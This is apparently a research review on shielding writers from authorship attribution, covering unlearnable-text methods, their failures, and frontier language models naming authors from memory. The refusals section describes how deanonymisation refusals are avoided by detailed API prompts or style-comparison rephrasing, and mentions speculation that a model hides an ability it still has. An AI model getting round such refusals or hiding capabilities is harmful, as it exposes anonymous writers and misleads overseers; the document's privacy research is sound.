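Here x_i is one of N texts, y_i is its true label, η_i is a small edit to the text, and L is the loss of a model f with weights θ. The defender alternates between the inner step, which finds the edit that makes the true label easiest to predict, and the outer step, which trains the model on the edited texts. UPTON instead searches for edits that raise the loss for the true author.

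Suppose a blog host ends every post by author A with "!" and every post by author B with "@". A model trained on these posts starts by giving each author a probability of 0.5. Once it has learned the symbols, it gives the right author 0.99. Each correction to a two-way classifier is proportional to the probability it gives the wrong answer, so as that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the corrections shrink fiftyfold. Learning almost stops before the model captures how often each author writes "however", so it has little basis for identifying the author of an anonymous post with neither symbol.

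Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, adapted the min-min method from images to text. They changed one word in each film review, news article or question-answering passage, using a small neural network to estimate which replacement would lower the loss most. They found that the search had produced its own markers. For each of four news categories, five words made up 91% to 100% of the first round of replacements.

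So they dropped the search and inserted symbols by hand, for example by changing the final full stop to "!" in positive reviews and "@" in negative ones. This also stopped BERT, a much larger model, from learning the task. When they marked only the "World" category of the news articles, BERT correctly classified 1.5% of new "World" articles and 93% of the others.

These markers kept the model from learning much from the marked reviews but did not damage what it had learned from other texts. Adding marked reviews to a set of ordinary ones changed accuracy by 0 to 1 points, while adding the same reviews unmarked raised it by 2 to 6. An attacker who already has enough unaltered text would therefore lose nothing. The markers are also easy to remove, and Li and colleagues worry that techniques for removing bias from models could neutralise them.

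### Inserting rare words without a model

The min-min search is slow. One round of edits took about four hours for 3,200 news articles. RegText, the method in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, needs no model at all. It gives each word w a score for each label y:

score(w, y) = log₂( p(w, y)^k / (p(w) × p(y)) ) − λ × log₂(1 + F_w)

The first part measures how strongly the word goes with the label, and the second penalises common words, where F_w is the number of times the word occurs. With the published settings, k = 3 and λ = 2, the formula simplifies. For words competing to mark the same label, it comes to

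3 × log₂(s) + 2 × log₂(F_w / (1 + F_w)) + a constant

where s is the share of the word's uses that fall under that label. The second term is close to zero for any word that occurs more than a few times, so what counts is how exclusively a word belongs to one label. Suppose 95% of the mentions of the director Christopher Nolan are in positive reviews, but only 65% of the uses of "good". "Nolan" then scores much higher. RegText scatters the top words at random through the texts with that label, in about 1% of positions.

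Five of six language models fine-tuned on altered film reviews judged sentiment less accurately than before fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.5%, whereas fine-tuning on the original reviews raised it to 97.8%. The protection was weaker on a more varied set of tasks. Mistral's base model still got most of the benefit of fine-tuning, rising from 15.4% to 57.9% with altered text, compared with 66.1% with the originals.

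Part of RegText's effect comes from adding random words. On the varied tasks, Llama 3.1 gained 31.3 points from training on the original text, 20.3 from text with random words inserted and 12.5 from RegText's version. An attacker can recover some of the lost gain by making the text noisier before training. Swapping in synonyms and adding spelling mistakes raised Llama's gain from RegText's version to 18.5 points.

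RegText would probably be a poor choice for hiding authors. The labels would be the authors' names, so the employee's highest-scoring words would be those that nobody else on the site uses, such as a pet phrase or the name of her street. RegText would add more of them to her blog. If one then appeared in her complaint, the firm's model would be more confident that she wrote it.

### Training a generator to make other models worse

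*TextCloak* drops the min-min objective, on the grounds that a low training loss doesn't guarantee failure in a language model that already knows a lot. It trains a rewriting model directly on the damage that its rewrites cause:

1. The rewriting model, based on Llama 3, receives a batch of questions with their answers and writes four new versions of the questions. The answers stay the same.
2. For each version, a copy of a surrogate model, Qwen3-8B, takes one fine-tuning step on the rewritten batch.
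3. The copy then answers a few unaltered questions that it hasn't seen, and its loss on them becomes the reward.
4. The reward falls if the rewrite's similarity to the original, or its fluency relative to the original, drops below 0.9.
5. The rewriting model shifts towards versions that scored above the group's average.

Suppose one version leaves the surrogate with a loss of 1.30 and has a similarity of 0.95, while another leaves it with a loss of 1.45 but has a similarity of only 0.70. If both are fluent, the first scores 1.30 and the second scores 1.45 − 0.20 = 1.25, so the first scores higher even though it damages the surrogate less.

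The edits can be hard to spot. In one maths problem, TextCloak inserted the phrase "After locating the other endpoint", which gives away part of the solution. A model trained on problems with such hints presumably learns to rely on them.

The experiments covered six datasets and nine language models. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, the same model that served as the surrogate.

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Trained on originals | Trained on TextCloak's version |
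|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

The average drop of 17.7 points is much larger than the drops from the older methods, which were all under 3 points, but about three-quarters of it comes from ARC-Challenge and MedQA. On MATH, MMLU-Pro and RACE, the model did better after training on the protected text than with no training, so it still learned something from the text.

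A defender can't expect the attacker to use the surrogate model. On the other eight models, the drop ranged from about 1 point to 47 across models and datasets. Sometimes a cruder method did more damage. For example, Llama 3.1 scored 59.7% on ARC-Challenge after training on TextCloak's version, but 51.2% after training on questions with five random tokens added to the end.

### TextCloak against an attacker who expects it

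The attacker in these experiments knows that the text may be protected and tries to defeat the protection by lowercasing the text, removing punctuation, stripping whitespace or paraphrasing everything. Another method is adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately disruptive changes so that it learns to resist them. *TextCloak* reports that the protection survived all of these. Adversarial training weakened it most and removing punctuation weakened it least. The paraphrasing result is the most relevant to authorship, because paraphrasing takes little effort and would remove many word-level edits.

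Diluting the protected text with clean text from other sources barely helped the attacker. When only 20% of 1,000 training examples were protected, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 40.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 62.7% to 32.0% on MedQA. In a harder test for the defender, the attacker had clean copies of part of the protected corpus. With 20% of the examples still protected, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and from 63.9% to 31.3% on MedQA.

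*TextCloak* concludes that leaked copies can't neutralise the protection unless the attacker has nearly the whole clean corpus. That holds only if he trains on all his data. With 800 clean examples and 200 protected ones, he could discard the 200. The model scores 78.7% on ARC-Challenge even before this training, so a score of 49.2% afterwards would show him that some of his data was harmful. He would need only a few clean questions to detect the drop. An attacker who continues training on UPTON's altered posts could likewise discard them.

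An attribution attacker at cold start is in a weaker position because he has no clean texts to test on, so he might take high accuracy on the altered posts as a sign that his model works. A strong shortcut would probably be most useful as a defence in this situation, but the experiments on it tested exam question answering, not authorship attribution.

### Learning a task, memorising a passage and recognising an author

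Researchers often describe all of these methods as protecting text from AI, but they protect against different things.

| Aim | The defence works if the trained model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model learning a task | does badly on new, unaltered questions or reviews | *Make Text Unlearnable*, RegText, TextCloak |
| Stop a model memorising passages | can't reproduce a text or reveal that it was in the training data | ExpShield |
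| Stop a model linking a style to a name | names the wrong author for an unaltered text | UPTON |

*ExpShield* (Liu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) targets only memorisation. It starts from the observation that models memorise a passage mainly through its least predictable words. Its strongest method uses a small public model to find those words and inserts an invisible character into them. The text looks the same to a reader, but GPT-2, which normally processes "language" as one unit, now processes it as four.

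The ExpShield paper measures protection with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. Even when the attacker had tampered with the model beforehand to make it memorise more, ExpShield cut the score on patient records from 0.953 to 0.550. Protection was weaker with a smaller editing budget, and the attacker still scored 0.892 against a model trained on protected Enron emails.

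This is weak evidence about authorship, because a model can identify an author from word counts alone, as with *The Federalist*, without having memorised a sentence. ExpShield keeps every visible character of the original, so anyone who removes the invisible ones recovers the author's style. Liu and colleagues assume that most companies won't remove them, since a training corpus can contain hundreds of billions of tokens. But a firm investigating an anonymous complaint has perhaps a few thousand words from each suspect, and a short script would clean them in seconds. Liu and colleagues also advise companies to filter invisible characters out of the text that users send to their models, and the same filter would work on training data.

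Preventing a model from learning a task doesn't hide the author either. A "!" at the end of each positive review may prevent a model from learning sentiment, but it leaves the reviewer's function words and sentence structure unchanged. A method that blocks one task may also not block another. RegText pushed most models below their starting accuracy on film reviews, but Qwen3-8B lost only 1.8 points on average in *TextCloak*'s tests, which mostly involve reasoning.

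TextCloak could conceivably hide authors as a side effect, since it uses a language model to rewrite the whole text. Its output was more predictable than the original, with an average perplexity of 11.4 instead of 17.8, which may mean it moves people's prose towards a common style. Testing whether it hides authors would require training an attribution model on rewritten posts and evaluating it on untouched ones.

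### Undoing the protection of images

Research on images is several years ahead of research on text, and it has shown several ways to undo this kind of protection.

The simplest way for an attacker to prepare is to start from a pretrained model. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier that had been pretrained on a large public collection. It reached 84.1% accuracy when trained on unprotected pictures from CIFAR-10. Six existing kinds of protection should have cut that to about 10%, the level of guessing, but accuracy stayed between 23.2% and 82.7%. The model already knew how to recognise shapes and objects, so it didn't need the shortcut that the protection adds to the pictures. When the researchers replaced its pretrained layers one at a time with random ones, the protection gradually started working again.

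They then built a protection for this situation, called BAIT. It trains the added pattern to push the model towards a wrong class even when the model can recognise what the picture shows, and it cut accuracy to 14.4%. BAIT is closer to UPTON, which also ties texts to the wrong label, than to a min-min shortcut. Text attackers nearly always start from pretrained models, and UPTON was effective against three of them, so the finding is less damaging to UPTON than to methods that rely on an easy marker.

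An attacker who can run the protection tool can do much better. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey. The tools raised a face recognition model's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77% for people who used them. The researchers then ran the tools on photographs of other celebrities and trained the model to treat the altered and unaltered pictures of each person as the same face. After that, the model made no more errors on protected people than on anyone else.

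They also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. An attacker can use such a detector to discard altered pictures and keep any clean ones. Being detected could also be a risk, because the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

A firm could try the same with a blog host that alters its users' posts. It could open accounts, submit essays, and train a model to ignore the differences between the originals and the published versions. This might be harder than with photographs, because UPTON moves each author towards a particular neighbour, so the changes to one account don't show how the host treats another. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might defeat this kind of training, though they call designing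 such a tool an open problem.

The attacker may not need to collect altered data. In the face recognition tests, one unprotected photograph among a person's altered ones was enough to break the protection. One unaltered blog post would probably help the attacker less, since a face is recognisable from one picture while attribution usually needs several thousand words. But someone who has written for a few other sites could easily have published that much unaltered text.

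### What a certificate guarantees

Some of these defences, including Fawkes and LowKey, did well in their designers' tests and then failed in later ones. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, tried to replace such tests with a guarantee. To show why one is needed, they first took a classifier that had been trained on protected CIFAR-10 pictures and was right about 10% of the time, and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean training pictures. Its accuracy rose to nearly 80%, although they allowed its weights to change only slightly.

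Their certificate gives an upper limit on how accurate a model can be on clean data after training on the protected data. The limit holds with high probability, but only for models whose weights fall in a certain set:

Θ̂ = { θ : θ ~ N(θ̂ + v, σ²I), ‖v‖ ≤ η }

θ̂ stands for the weights of a surrogate that the defender trains on the protected data. The set contains models reached by shifting those weights by a distance of at most η and then adding random noise of size σ. So the defender can say that no matter how the attacker trains, if his model ends up near the surrogate, it will probably be no more accurate than the limit. Wang and colleagues' method also covers an attacker who takes a poisoned model and repairs it with clean data, as long as the repair moves the weights by no more than η. They also designed protected data that lowers the limit.

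The defender can't make the attacker's model end up near the surrogate. The certificate doesn't cover a model with a different architecture, because its weights are different altogether. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing attackers in general from the subset they can certify against. For a blog host, that subset might include a firm that fine-tunes the same version of BERT in roughly the same way. It would exclude a firm that uses RoBERTa, counts function words or asks a commercial language model. This "provable" protection therefore differs from differential privacy, whose guarantee holds whatever the attacker does afterwards.

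### Published text can't be revised

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, describe the field as a game of cat and mouse, in which each new attack prompts a better protection. This is a fair description of the research, but later improvements cannot change the copies of a person's text that an attacker has already made. The defender in *TextCloak* works under the same limit, protecting the corpus once and unable to intervene after its release.

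Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this argument about photographs in 2021, and their experiments show how quickly a protection can stop working. LowKey was released in January 2021, and CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released the same month, defeated it after some further training on faces. In another test, the researchers altered pictures to fool a group of the best image classifiers of 2015. The changes also fooled other classifiers from around that time but hardly affected later ones.

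Upgrading to a stronger version of a tool doesn't make up for pictures already altered with a weaker one. Fawkes's first version protected people only against the one face recognition model it had targeted, and its second version worked against several more. But when a person had used the first version for half of their pictures and the second for the rest, a model that the second version could defeat on its own made errors only 6% of the time, because the weakly protected half was enough to identify them.

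An attacker can also easily get clean data by using only pictures from before the first protection tools existed. Similarly, if a blog host announced that it would start altering posts on a certain date, an attacker could use only earlier posts. Even perfect protection would come too late for people who already have a long public record.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait and how fast attribution improves. A firm that wants to identify a complainant this month has to use today's methods, but a government that keeps an archive of a dissident's essays can try again every year.

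### Whether disguised anonymous texts have the same weakness

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say the order of moves is reversed when people disguise themselves at test time. The system's builder has to choose a model first, and the person hiding can adapt to it. This is true for someone who paints their face before walking past a camera whose software they have already tested, provided that nobody keeps the footage.

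An anonymous complaint usually stays on file with someone who can run later models on it. So the employee has the advantage of moving last only if the firm tries to identify her just once, with a model she could anticipate.

Still, the argument covers only changes that mislead a model while leaving the person recognisable to other people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude techniques that remove or replace a face, because these leave no identifying features for a better model to find. Obfuscated text can be either kind. Mutant-X leaves most of the author's habits in place, and retraining restored almost all of the attacker's accuracy against it. A full rewrite by a language model discards much more, and retraining helped far less against Khan and colleagues' rewrites. A future model might find traces that current ones miss, but it can't recover a habit that is no longer in the text, though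 it can still use any facts the writer left in.

A platform that alters signed posts can remove far less of an author's style, because users will accept only light edits. Most of the style remains in the published post, so the protection lasts only until a model learns to ignore the edits.

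## Language models that already know the author

The methods described so far require the firm to gather the employee's blog posts, and usually to train a model on them, before it can identify her. A commercial language model can make both steps unnecessary because its developer has already trained it on a large part of the public web, probably including her blog. The firm can try attribution from memory, which means pasting in the complaint and asking the model who wrote it.

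People began to notice this ability in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It couldn't name friends of hers who publish little under their own names, though some of its wrong guesses were other people in the same circle.

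A blogger with a small readership reported a similar result on the forum LessWrong in *Claude knows who you are*. One reader who tried it had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from familiar subject matter than from style. Reports like these can't show how often the attack works or on whom, so Desai and colleagues tested it on thousands of texts.

### One text and one prompt

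Desai and colleagues gave each model one text and asked it to name the author as precisely as it could, even if unsure. The model also had to list the features it noticed, quote the passages that showed them, explain which ones were decisive, and state its confidence from 0 to 1. It had no web access, tools or candidate names.

In one case, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, read a review from the journal *Nature Sustainability* and correctly named the reviewer, with a stated confidence of 27%. Some of the clues it used came from the review's content, in which the reviewer mentioned being a wellbeing researcher and took a specialist's position on whether economic growth makes countries happier in the long run. The only stylistic clues were British spelling and slightly non-native syntax.

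A model could also do well because it memorised the exact text and its author's name during training. To rule this out, the researchers used 18,677 texts that were either private or newer than the models' training data. The largest set was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that never published the reviews or who wrote them. Only one researcher, who had been a programme chair of the conference, handled this set. Six volunteers contributed 398 of their own confidential reviews.

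The remaining texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They were signed journal reviews, research papers on language processing, short stories and novel excerpts, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The researchers removed bylines, usernames and bibliographies but kept passages in which writers cited their own work. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author.

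| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Volunteers' reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
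| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Even the lower figures are far above chance, because guessing without a candidate list would almost never succeed. Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit, although Anthropic released the two models less than two months apart. DeepSeek, the only model tested whose weights anyone can download, did badly throughout.

These figures don't carry over directly to an ordinary employee. The ICML reviewers were machine learning researchers, and many had published a lot under their own names. For the papers, an answer counted as correct if it named any co-author. Fable 5.2 also identified the author more often when the text was longer, in 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000, and a complaint is likely to be closer in length to the shorter stories.

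A firm, however, has a staff directory, which could give the model a list of candidates. The researchers repeated the test on 2,000 ICML reviews and told Fable 5.2 to choose from the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, which limited the possible score to 84%, so the model identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have. A staff directory would probably help less, because a name is useful only if the model associates some writing or subject with it.

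### Familiarity with the writer

Attribution accuracy depends mainly on how much of a person's writing the model is likely to have seen. Desai and colleagues counted how often each Reddit user posted in the same community between June 2025 and May 2026, and compared these counts with the share of comments that the models attributed correctly.

| Posts and comments in the year | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
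|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 69% | 36% |

Fable 5.2's overall accuracy of 31% therefore overstates the risk to a typical user, since active people also wrote more of the test comments. Averaged over users, its accuracy was 24%. Accuracy also differed between communities. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum but 13% in an anthropology forum. One possible reason is that AI companies collect more text about programming.

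Fiction followed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the authors of all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile.

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so the researchers also asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3. This rating was a better predictor of correct identification than posting activity. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Among the reviewers, how often a person's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text, predicted accuracy better than their number of papers or citations. What other people write about someone may add to the model's familiarity with them.

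The employee could ask a model to rate how well it knows her name, but a low rating wouldn't mean she is safe. On Reddit, more than half of Gemini 4 Argon's correct answers were for accounts whose average rating was below 1.5. The LessWrong blogger also found that Claude denied knowing anything about him and then named him from his writing.

An attacker can also make the model think for longer. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. It stayed near 90% for very familiar accounts and rose from 0% to 8% for unfamiliar ones. The same model may therefore still identify someone it missed in a quick query if the attacker pays for more reasoning.

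### How far an accuser can trust the name

A firm that asks a model to name the author always gets some answer, so it needs to know when to trust that answer. For the texts that had appeared online, Desai and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with how often it was right.

| Model | Answers with stated confidence of at least 25% | Correct among those answers | Wrong despite stated confidence of at least 80%, as a share of all answers |
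|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25.0% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.1% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.7% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2's stated confidence is too low. An attacker who ignored every answer below 25% confidence would correctly identify about 22% of writers (25.0% × 86.6%), with a precision of about 87%. With DeepSeek, more than nine in ten accusations under the same rule would be wrong.

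Asking the model for the author's name several times also helps the attacker. Over five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 25% of them, wrong every time for 63%, and right in only some runs for 12%. Its wrong answers often changed between runs, so agreement across several runs is some evidence that the name is right.

A model's attribution isn't proof of authorship, because someone else can imitate the writer. In one experiment, Opus 5.5 was given only a username and a community and wrote two comments in that user's style. It was then asked who had written them. There were 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments. For 74 of them, it attributed at least one imitation to the real user. A colleague with a grudge could use the same method to write a complaint that a model might attribute to a well-known blogger on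 the staff.

### Rewriting helps, but less than against trained classifiers

Desai and colleagues also tested rewriting as a defence. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the style harder to identify while keeping the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name each text's author. The figures after rewriting are averages over the two versions. The journal reviews are a subset of about 700.

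| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Rewriting cut the models' correct identifications by more than 60% on the volunteers' reviews and by about a third on Reddit. It had the least effect on stories and papers. Opus 5.5 identified four fewer of the 118 papers and seven or eight fewer of the 199 stories. These drops may be partly or wholly due to chance, because when the researchers ran Opus 5.5 three times on another sample of unchanged texts, its accuracy ranged from 21.6% to 25.6%. Argon's drop on papers was larger, at eight out of 120.

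Rewriting protected well-known writers least. Opus 5.5 named the authors of 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and it still named the authors of 27 or 28 of them after rewriting.

These results are much worse for the writer than those from Wang's 2025 tests, where small models brought trained classifiers close to chance. But Desai and colleagues used only one rewriting model and one prompt, and earlier tests showed that the choice of rewriter can matter a lot. They also didn't run Fable 5.2, the strongest attacker, on the rewritten texts, so the table probably understates how identifiable the writers remain.

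Writers who let a model do more of the work seem to have been much harder to identify. The commercial detector Pangram labelled 770 of the journal reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of them, compared with 45.4% of the reviews that Pangram labelled human. Some of those 770 reviews may have had their content as well as their wording chosen by a model. Their reviewers may also be less well known, so the comparison doesn't measure how much protection the AI writing itself gave them.

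### Why the content gives people away

The rewriting prompt told the model to keep the content, and content is a large part of what identifies people. Self-citation is the clearest example. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 80% of those, compared with 17% of the rest. A rewrite that preserves the content also preserves the citation. Deleting the citation isn't enough to prevent identification, because the model also named some reviewers who hadn't cited themselves.

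Desai and colleagues then tested how often a model can identify an author from a paper's subject alone. They took 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled human and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on each problem, without asking who had written the paper. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the whole text and asked who wrote it, it named an author for 76%. So for most of the papers it could attribute, knowing who works on the problem was enough, and a change of style wouldn't help those authors.

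Journal reviews gave the opposite result. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% from the review itself. Many experts could review a given paper, so its topic does little to identify the reviewer. The identifying information is in what the reviewer chose to criticise and how they phrased it. This may partly explain why rewriting protected reviewers more than it protected paper authors.

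Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether a paper's content can identify its author even among people in the same field. They gave a model the title and abstract of a paper published after its training, along with five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, chose the right one 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time on the same task, which Gloire and Mitra present as a nearly fourfold advantage for the model. That comparison overstates the advantage because the researchers did worse than chance. Random guessing among five names would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance.

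The result also depends on who the other four candidates are. The researchers measured how often the true author was in a "suspect set", the smallest group of candidates whose combined probability, according to the model, was at least half.

| Other candidates | Average size of suspect set | True author in the set | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84% | 36% |
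| Similar authors, from Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 62% | 39% |
| Similar authors, from OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51% | 56% |

Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are databases of research papers, and OpenAlex supplied the closer matches. The model did no better than random guessing against those candidates on this measure. An abstract may therefore place an author in a small field without distinguishing them from close colleagues. The firm's problem is similar, because the people who could have written the complaint probably know the same things.

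### Linking accounts through facts

A language model can identify an author from memory only if it already knows them. Lermen and colleagues built an attack that also works on people the model doesn't know, because it looks up facts they have inadvertently revealed. The attack matches LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. A language model first summarises each account's posts as a biographical profile, and a vector search shortlists the 100 accounts closest to a given LinkedIn profile. A cheap model then picks the most likely match or declines to pick one, and a stronger model compares the pair in detail and gives a confidence score. The attacker keeps only the matches above a chosen score.

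With 1,000 accounts to choose from and the threshold set for 90% precision, the attack found the right account for 68% of people. With about 89,000 accounts, it still found 55%. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as cities and programming languages, found 0.1%, and vector search alone found about 26%.

A style rewrite would do almost nothing here because the matching models see a summary of what the person revealed, which omits most of the person's phrasing. Revealing less does protect people. A separate test on Reddit measured how often people's comments in one film forum could be linked to their comments in others. At 90% precision, 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places were linked, compared with 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

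The Hacker News users had all publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, so they may have been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates recall. They expect it to affect precision less, because there is no obvious reason for the attack to make more false matches on careful people.

The researchers also tried to identify people who had some reason to expect privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them had described their past research. An agent with web search tried to identify those 33, and the researchers judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly. In their other web-search experiments, the cost was $1 to $4 per profile.

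The firm could do the same with the complaint. If the employee mentions that she moved from the Leeds office in March and has a background in chemistry, an agent can search for people who match those details, even if no model was trained on her blog.

### Using the attacker's tool as an adviser

An attribution system that explains its answers can also show a writer what to change. Zhang and Zhang built SALA (Stylometry-Assisted LLM Analysis) with this use in mind. Ordinary code measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and distinct words in two articles. GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, then uses the measurements to estimate how likely it is that one person wrote both.

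The counts were necessary. When the language model compared the articles directly, with only a few samples per author, it labelled nearly every pair as different, and its F1 was about 0.5, no better than guessing. SALA also needed a prepared database of journalists' articles. With the database, its list of 20 candidates included the true author 78% of the time. When SALA had to build the list from a web search and the model's own knowledge, it included the true author 1.2% of the time. GPT-4.1 could identify few authors from memory, unlike Fable 5.2 a year and a half later.

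As an adviser, SALA lists the features that contributed most to an attribution and turns them into rewriting instructions, such as varying sentence length or replacing a favourite technical term. The table compares this with plain paraphrasing.

| Version of the article | F1 with a known suspect | True author among top three in an open search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
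| Guided rewrite | 0.561 | 1.2% |

The guided rewrite nearly defeated SALA even when the attacker already suspected the right author, but the plain paraphrase did not. However, Zhang and Zhang used SALA both to choose the edits and to judge the result, and they didn't test the rewritten articles against a different attacker. Mutant-X similarly did well against the classifier that had guided it.

Frontier models make this approach more realistic. The employee usually can't access a classifier that her firm trains, but she can buy access to the same commercial models as the firm. She can paste in her draft, ask who wrote it, and change whatever features appear in the model's explanation. This lets her test the draft on the attacker's actual tool instead of a surrogate model.

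She should run the test several times, since Fable 5.2 was right on some runs and wrong on others for about one comment in eight. She also has to keep her account details away from the model. Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. One of Piper's readers found that Claude was guessing writers he had listed in his settings.

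The explanations may also mislead her. Piper thought that Claude's reasons for naming her were often nonsense, invented afterwards. In a sample of explanations for ICML reviews, a fact-checking model with web search found support for 96% of the outside facts that it could assess. But a true fact may have had nothing to do with the model's choice, so removing the features it cites may leave the ones that mattered.

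She also has to send the draft to the company that runs the model, and a clean result says nothing about the next release.

### Refusals

Developers could reduce the risk by training models to decline these requests, and current models sometimes do. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a sample of 500 Reddit comments, in which familiar accounts were over-represented, and varied the product and the wording of the request. They found that how often the model declined depended heavily on both.

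| Access and prompt | Refusals | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one-line question | 443 | 22 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 199 | 145 |
| Direct programming interface, one-line question | 77 | 157 |
| Direct programming interface, detailed prompt | 16 | 181 |

A casual user of Claude Code would conclude that the model can't or won't name authors, but someone who pays for the API and asks for a structured analysis gets eight times as many correct names. Fable 5.2's refusals mostly cited the harm of naming the wrong person and only sometimes mentioned privacy.

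Other evidence suggests that refusals are easy to avoid. Zhang and Zhang found that models refused an explicit request to deanonymise an author but often complied when asked to compare an article's style with that of known authors. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block their attack, which consists of summarising, searching and ranking, steps that each look harmless alone.

A change in one model may not last into the next. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the LessWrong blogger reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that it refused far more often than Opus 4.7 and never named him when it did guess. Some readers thought Anthropic had trained the model to hide an ability it still had, while others thought the ability had declined. One reader found that Opus 4.8 attributed one text correctly but failed on another that Opus 4.7 had attributed. Opus 5.5,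 released about four months later, identified who wrote nearly half of the ICML reviews.

### What altering signed texts could still do

Attribution from memory leaves little room for a training-time defence. The employee's old posts have already influenced existing models. Deleting the posts won't change those models' weights, and later models may learn from copies that other people have. As with UPTON's warm start, the attacker already has an accurate model, but here a company maintains it and he doesn't need to keep any data.

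A blog host can still alter posts that nobody has collected yet. Fable 5.2's training data runs to June 2026, so a post from December could only influence a later model. Altering posts might help someone who starts writing now, because future models could be trained only on the altered versions of her work. For someone with ten years of posts online, the altered ones would be a small addition to a large unaltered record.

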